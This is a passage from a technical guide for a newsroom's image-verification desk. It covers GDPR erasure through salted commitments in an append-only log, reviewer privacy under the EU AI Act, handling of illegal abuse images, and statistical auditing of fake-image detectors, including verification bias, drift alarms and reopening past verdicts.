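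| Picture that the desk never used | No general minimum | A few weeks |
| Random audit sample | Only as long as the audit requires it | Until the audit and any recalibration are finished |
| Published verdict and its evidence | Time limits for lawsuits vary; one year for defamation in England and Wales | While the verdict is online, plus the time limit |
| Anything relevant to a lawsuit | A duty to preserve evidence | Until the case ends |

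At 10,000 pictures a day, a desk that kept everything for six months would store about 1.8 million pictures, many showing people who don't know the desk has them. If the desk deletes unused pictures after a few weeks, it can no longer replay the decisions about them, so the random sample is worth keeping longer than the rest.

### Erasing data behind an append-only log

The reader who sent the burning bus picture might ask the desk to delete her name. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims, and EU countries exempt journalism to different degrees. The desk may therefore be able to keep the verdict, but it might have no good reason to keep her name. If the desk had written her name into the append-only log, it couldn't remove the name without breaking later proofs.

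Logging a hash instead of the data can still expose personal information. Nobody can reverse SHA-256, but someone with a copy of an intimate photograph could hash it, find the same value in the log and learn when the desk received it. Names are even easier to recover, because an attacker can hash every name in a staff directory and look for matches. A perceptual hash is worse for pictures, since it also matches resized copies and reveals a little of the pattern of light and dark.

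In 2019, the Spanish data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned in a joint paper that people may still be identifiable from hashed data, especially if there are few possible inputs. The European Data Protection Board's 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains, which are append-only like the decision log, advise against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles.

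The desk can enter a salted commitment instead. This is a hash of the data together with a long random value, the salt, which stays secret:

1. Divide the record into parts that the desk may have to erase separately, such as the picture and its hashes, the sender, the reviewer, and everything else.
2. Give each part its own 256-bit random value r, and compute C = SHA-256(r ‖ part).
3. Combine the results into L = SHA-256(C1 ‖ C2 ‖ C3 ‖ C4), and enter only L in the log.
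4. Store the parts and their random values outside the log.
5. To erase the sender, delete her part and its random value, including any backups, but keep C2.

An auditor can still compute L from the three remaining parts and C2, so the verdict remains verifiable. Someone who guesses the sender's name can't confirm it without also guessing the random value. Each record needs its own salt, because the desk would have to keep a shared salt for the other records and could still use it to test guesses about the erased one.

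Signing the records directly can undo this protection, because anyone with the public key and a signature on an unsalted record can test guesses about what the record contained. The pipeline and the reviewer should sign the commitments instead. The intake server's entries also need salts. The server can give the sender the salt with her picture number, so that she can still check that the log contains her file. Anyone who received a salt can keep using it after the desk deletes its own copy. The GDPR generally requires the desk to tell recipients about an erasure.

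Deleting one record from an old backup may be impractical. The desk can instead encrypt each part with its own key from the start and later delete the key. This is weaker than deleting the data, since the encrypted copy survives and someone may have kept the key or may eventually break the encryption.

It isn't settled whether the leftover commitment counts as personal data. CNIL, the French data protection authority, wrote in 2018 that deleting the information needed to check a commitment comes close to the effect of erasure, but that it still needs to be assessed whether the two are equivalent. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes may be personal for an organisation that can identify the people, but not for one that can't. A witness that sees only commitments therefore has a stronger case than the desk that they aren't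 personal data. The rules may also change. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that EU governments have agreed their position on a proposal to simplify data protection law.

After an erasure, the desk should log a signed notice with the date, the part it deleted and the legal ground, but no name. Someone outside the verification team should approve each erasure, or an editor could use a supposed privacy request to erase the record of a mistake.

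### Reviewers' privacy

The decision record also contains a lot about the reviewer, including when she worked, what she first thought and whether the software changed her mind. Calling her R-07 doesn't make the record anonymous, because the desk knows who R-07 is. If every public entry had a signature from her key, outsiders could work out her hours, and anyone who identified her from one case could find her others. The desk can keep her signature in the private part of the record and store the list matching codes to names separately.

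A system that assigns pictures to reviewers may be high-risk under the EU AI Act even when the image checks aren't. The list of high-risk uses on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes AI that allocates tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or evaluates their performance. This could cover software that learns each reviewer's error rate and uses it to assign pictures, in which case the desk would have to inform the reviewers and their representatives before using it. Assigning pictures by declared expertise, such as knowledge of munitions, seems less likely to qualify.

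The desk should also be careful about how it monitors fatigue, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. The AI Act Service Desk treats monitoring police officers' fatigue for occupational safety as permissible, but comparing results on test images by hour of the shift is simpler and doesn't require analysing anyone's face.

### Images that are illegal to keep

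The rule to archive the original file doesn't apply to child sexual abuse images. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, generally with no exception for journalism. In the UK and many other places, the offence also covers realistic AI-generated images, so the desk shouldn't run a detector to decide whether it may keep one.

If a reviewer opens a picture that appears to show child sexual abuse, she should stop the review and report it immediately through a procedure agreed with a lawyer. The software must block further copies, including uploads to search engines, hosted models and partner newsrooms. Whether the desk then preserves or destroys the file depends on the law and on instructions from the authorities. US online services, for example, must report apparent abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the reported material for a year. A newsroom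 that isn't such a service can't assume that this rule allows it to keep a copy.

The decision record can contain the time, the action taken and the report number, but not the picture, a thumbnail or a detailed description. Nobody at the desk can replay the case, so the record should mark it "documented only".

The desk also can't generate such images to fill gaps in its test set. From 2 December 2026, the European Union bans using AI to create child sexual abuse images or realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. The regulation's preamble allows for testing whether an AI system complies with the ban on abuse images, where national law allows it, but that doesn't permit a news desk to make training examples for its detector.

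## Auditing the pipeline from its records

An outsider can use the decision records to find out how often the desk is wrong, which the desk can't easily do itself. Nobody seems to have published such an audit of a newsroom's image checks, so the following procedure is a proposal.

### An audit in seven steps

Suppose a university team audits 30 days of work, during which 300,000 pictures arrived. Before looking at any results, its auditor writes down which measures she will calculate, how she will group the pictures, and which results would count as a failure.

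1. She gets the log's latest signed root from the witnesses, not from the desk, and asks the desk for a consistency proof from an older root.
2. Her software checks every record's signatures and receipt, and whether each key was valid when the record entered the log. She needs access to the private parts of the records and their random values for this.
3. She reconciles the counts. The intake server issued 300,000 numbers, and each needs a decision record, a place in the queue or an explanation.
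4. She draws a random sample of flagged pictures and another of cleared ones.
5. She replays the sampled records, apart from the steps that the desk could only document. If 300 replay without a failure, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would fail.
6. People who don't work for the desk judge the sampled pictures afresh. They see the file and its caption, but not the verdict, the score or whether the software flagged the picture.
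7. She compares the new judgments with the recorded verdicts.

The desk deletes unused pictures after a few weeks, so an auditor who draws the whole sample at the end of the month may find some of the pictures gone. It is safer to draw each day's sample once the witnesses have signed that day's root. The random number used to select the sample should come from a source that neither side controls, such as that evening's lottery draw. If the desk could predict the sample, it could take more care over the pictures in it.

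Fact-checkers may expose a fake between the review and the audit, so the auditor may know more than the reviewer did. The auditor should count that fake as a miss, but the miss doesn't mean the reviewer was careless.

### Why missed fakes stay invisible

If the desk reviews only flagged pictures, it finds 160 fakes a day and knows of none that the detector missed, so the detector's recall looks like 100%. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. According to *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, it usually arises because doctors order the expensive examination that settles the diagnosis mostly for patients who tested positive.

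The audit therefore has to include cleared pictures. If the judges examine 100 of them a day for 30 days and find 12 fakes among the 3,000, the rate is 0.4%. At that rate, about 37 of the 9,350 pictures cleared each day would be missed fakes. The 95% interval is wide, from about 19 to 65 a day, because the estimate is based on only 12 fakes.

The judges saw every flagged picture but only one in 93.5 of the cleared ones, so the auditor has to count each cleared picture in the sample 93.5 times when combining them with the flagged ones. Begg and Greenes proposed this correction for medical tests. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes it as using the proportions among verified patients to fill in the expected numbers among unverified patients.

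| Method | Apparent recall | Apparent false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged pictures only | 100% | 100% |
| Flagged and cleared pictures, unweighted | 99.8% | 83% |
| Flagged and cleared pictures, weighted | 81% | 5% |
| Actual rates in the example | 80% | 5% |

The interval for the corrected recall is about 71–89%. The correction assumes that the examined pictures were a random sample of the cleared ones. If the desk chose them and left out blurred screenshots, weighting couldn't correct the estimate.

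#### Samples drawn at different rates

An auditor may want to examine more of the cleared pictures that came close to the threshold. Suppose 1,350 of the 9,350 are borderline and 8,000 have low scores, and the judges examine 60 and 40 a day:

| Cleared pictures | Examined in 30 days | Fakes found | Each counts as | Implied misses a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Borderline score | 1,800 | 27 | 22.5 | 20 |
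| Low score | 1,200 | 3 | 200 | 20 |
| Total | 3,000 | 30 | | 40 |

Without the weights, 30 fakes in 3,000 would imply about 94 misses a day, more than twice the right answer.

This sample contained more fakes than a plain random sample would have, which is useful for recalibration. But the estimate of total misses is slightly less certain, because half of it depends on three pictures. Examining about 30 borderline and 70 low-score pictures a day would have been better for estimating misses.

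In practice, a picture can also reach a reviewer because two checks disagree or because an editor wants it for the front page. The auditor must calculate the probability of review for each combination of triggers, which she can do only if the records include the reason for each routing decision.

### When the audit's own labels are wrong

Fakes are so rare among cleared pictures that even careful judges can distort the estimate. Suppose they catch 90% of the fakes and wrongly call 0.5% of genuine pictures fake. In the plain sample of 3,000, they would report about 26 fakes instead of 12. The estimated number of missed fakes would rise to about 80 a day, and estimated recall would fall to 67%.

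If the auditor knows the judges' error rates, she can correct for them:

true share of fakes = (reported share − judges' false-positive rate) ÷ (judges' recall − judges' false-positive rate)

With the figures above, this gives 0.4% again. But if she wrongly believed that the judges' false-positive rate was 0.8%, the formula would give only about six misses a day. Having a second person check all 26 supposed fakes seems much better, and would take less than three hours at six minutes each. She can measure how many fakes the judges miss by mixing known fakes into the sample.

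Meta estimates the precision of its moderation (the share of removals that were correct) by having people label a sample of removals. It may use a second labeller and have a third person settle disagreements. Changes in labelling can still look like changes in what people post on the platform. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured share of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because of new reviewer training and workflows.

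A second opinion helps less if everybody makes the same mistake. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, warn that the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors may all misread a rule in the same way. The audit then shows high precision, few appeals succeed, and nothing reveals the problem. This is a good reason to recruit judges who didn't train with the desk's reviewers.

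### What to publish, and how it can mislead

| Measure | How someone can game or misread it | What to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk by image type | Merging a bad category with a good one | The number of pictures judged and the interval for each type |
| Reviewer overrides, and the share that were right | Reading a high share as proof of skill | The share of flagged fakes that reviewers let through |
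| Agreement between readers | Letting readers confer, or testing them on easy pictures | Kappa, and agreement on pictures that either reader called fake |
| Waiting time | Leaving out pictures that reached their deadline | The time within which the desk finished 95% of reviews, and the share that timed out |
| Reversals on appeal | Refusing valid appeals | Decisions open to appeal, appeals and reversals for the same group of decisions |
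| Replay failures | Widening the tolerance, or marking more steps "documented only" | The tolerance and the share of steps replayed |

Estimates for small categories need particular care because they rest on few images. If the sample includes 100 war photographs and none is fake, the desk can conclude only that fakes probably make up less than 3% of that category.

Override figures are easy to misread because most flags are wrong. A reviewer who overrode every flag without looking would be right 75% of the time. If reviewers miss 10% of fakes and reject 5% of genuine pictures, they override about 482 of the 650 daily flags. Of those overrides, 97% are right, but the other 16 let fakes through.

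The choice of denominator can matter even more. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. For the same quarter, it put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, in a passage quoted by Social Media Today. These figures are compatible, but someone whose post Meta has removed will care about precision. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of around 91% and 92% at the end of June 2026. Precision does not account for violating posts that Meta left up.

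#### What appeals can prove

Agarwal and colleagues at Meta use the number of removals reversed on appeal as a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence and under the same rules, it has admitted a mistake. The share of appeals that succeed isn't an error rate, because people who appeal aren't a random sample.

In their example, a platform has promised that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. If every reversal was an admission of error, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The platform would still have missed its target if up to 36% of the reversals weren't admissions of error, for instance because it restored some posts as a goodwill gesture. The count must include only reversals of those million removals, whenever they happened, rather than all reversals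 made in the same months.

The test can show that a platform missed its target, but it can't confirm that the platform met it. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can never exceed the 3% limit, so the test should return "uninformative". A platform can also make the test meaningless by defining accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, because it can then raise its measured accuracy by refusing appeals. The work is theoretical, and Agarwal and colleagues haven't tried the test on real records.

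### What audits of platforms have established

The closest real examples are the reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from platforms on the accuracy of their automated moderation. These reports cover all kinds of content, so they don't show how well a platform recognises fake pictures.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in the EU's common format, from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. These are some of the platforms' own figures:

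| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Taken literally, YouTube's three figures mean that its software misses almost every violation in users' content. If they all describe the same content, about 1.1% of that content breaks the rules, and software that flagged nothing would be just as accurate. YouTube may instead have calculated recall in an unusual way, but Trujillo and colleagues couldn't tell from the published data.

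Definitions may also explain apparent changes over time. TikTok (2025) claimed an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The drop to 91.8% in the new format might reflect worse software or a different calculation.

Trujillo and colleagues then did a version of the count reconciliation in step 3. Platforms must send a statement for each restriction to a public EU database, so the counts in the database and the platforms' reports should roughly agree. For actions platforms took on their own initiative under their rules, YouTube reported 29.95 million on users' content, but the database had 0.17 million. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million, but the database had 0.15 million. Facebook's two totals were much closer, at 171.81 and 183.87 million.

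These gaps show that the records are inconsistent, but not which total is right. Comparing the two sources also can't reveal actions missing from both. The database contains no posts, so Trujillo and colleagues couldn't check whether any decision was correct. The European Commission discussed such inconsistencies with platforms at a workshop in December 2026.

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, reviews the posts themselves and judges whether the platform followed its own policies. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 cases where it could review the content. In another 7,378 cases, it didn't receive the content and decided for the user by default. Counting those cases as errors would raise the figure to 88%, but that would mostly measure the platforms' failure to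 send files. The 59% applies only to disputes that people chose to bring.

Professional auditors have access to more, but they can decline to assess parts of a platform's compliance. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that KPMG didn't assess several of TikTok's duties, including transparency, because regulators were already investigating them. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Nobody can calculate recall from those figures, because the number of AI-generated videos without a label is unknown. Checking a random sample of unlabelled videos would have given an estimate.

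### Drift alarms

An audit every few months is too slow to catch a sudden fault, so the desk should also track its measures daily and raise an alarm when one moves outside its normal range. A common limit is three standard deviations from the usual value. If the desk tracks 20 independent measures, it can expect a false alarm about every 19 days.

Some faults are easy to spot in daily counts but can disappear in a quarterly average. For example, if the false-positive rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the number of flags jumps from 650 to 1,140 in a day. Meta reported that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, although its mistake rate was otherwise steady.

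Missed fakes are much harder to notice. If recall falls from 80% to 60%, misses double from 40 to 80 a day, but flags fall only from 650 to 610, which could be ordinary variation. The random sample will reveal the change slowly. At 100 cleared pictures a day, it normally contains about three fakes a week, which would rise to about six. An alarm set at seven fakes a week would go off falsely about once in 30 weeks, but would catch the doubling in only about 39% of weeks. The desk can detect software faults sooner by running a fixed set of known fakes every day, but this won't reveal a new generator.

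An alarm can also go off when the detector hasn't changed. If the base rate drops from 2% to 1% after a riot, the share of flags that are correct falls from 24.6% to 13.9%. The desk should check the raw counts and the base rate before blaming the model.

Agarwal and colleagues identify a less obvious mistake, which is to raise an alarm when a platform's reversals exceed the highest error rate that its latest audit allows. When moderation gets worse, a correct audit raises that limit too, so the alarm goes off only if the audit or the counts are faulty. To detect worse decisions, the platform needs a fixed target that it set beforehand.

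### Reopening past verdicts

Suppose an alarm leads the desk to discover that detector version 4.2 gives very low scores to fakes with a lot of smoke. The desk used that version for 60 days, on 600,000 pictures. It can find their records by searching for the model file's hash, which is safer than searching for the version name because somebody may have replaced the file without changing the name.

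The search should include verdicts that relied on the detector indirectly. When the software reuses an old verdict for a new copy of a picture, the new record may not mention the detector, so each reused verdict needs a link to the original record.

If only the calibrator was wrong, the desk can recalculate all 600,000 probabilities from the recorded logits, even for pictures it has deleted. If the detector was faulty, the desk has to replace it and run the new one on the pictures themselves. If the desk keeps unused pictures for three weeks, about 210,000 recent ones remain, along with older ones that it published. It should mark the rest "cannot be re-examined" and not assume the original results were right.

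If the new version would send 900 of the surviving pictures to a person, reviewing them at six minutes each would take 90 hours. The desk can rank them by the chance that the verdict will change, multiplied by the harm if the old verdict was wrong. A published accusation comes before a gallery picture, and a picture still online comes before one the desk never used. Reviewers should judge the reopened pictures without seeing the old verdicts. They should also check a random sample of pictures whose route didn't change, or the desk will again learn nothing about the fakes its new detector misses.

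The burning bus picture would rank low because its verdict depends on the old post and the road signs. It still needs a correction, because verdict 1 includes the claim that low scores are about five times as common among genuine pictures as among fakes, and that claim is no longer reliable for pictures full of smoke.
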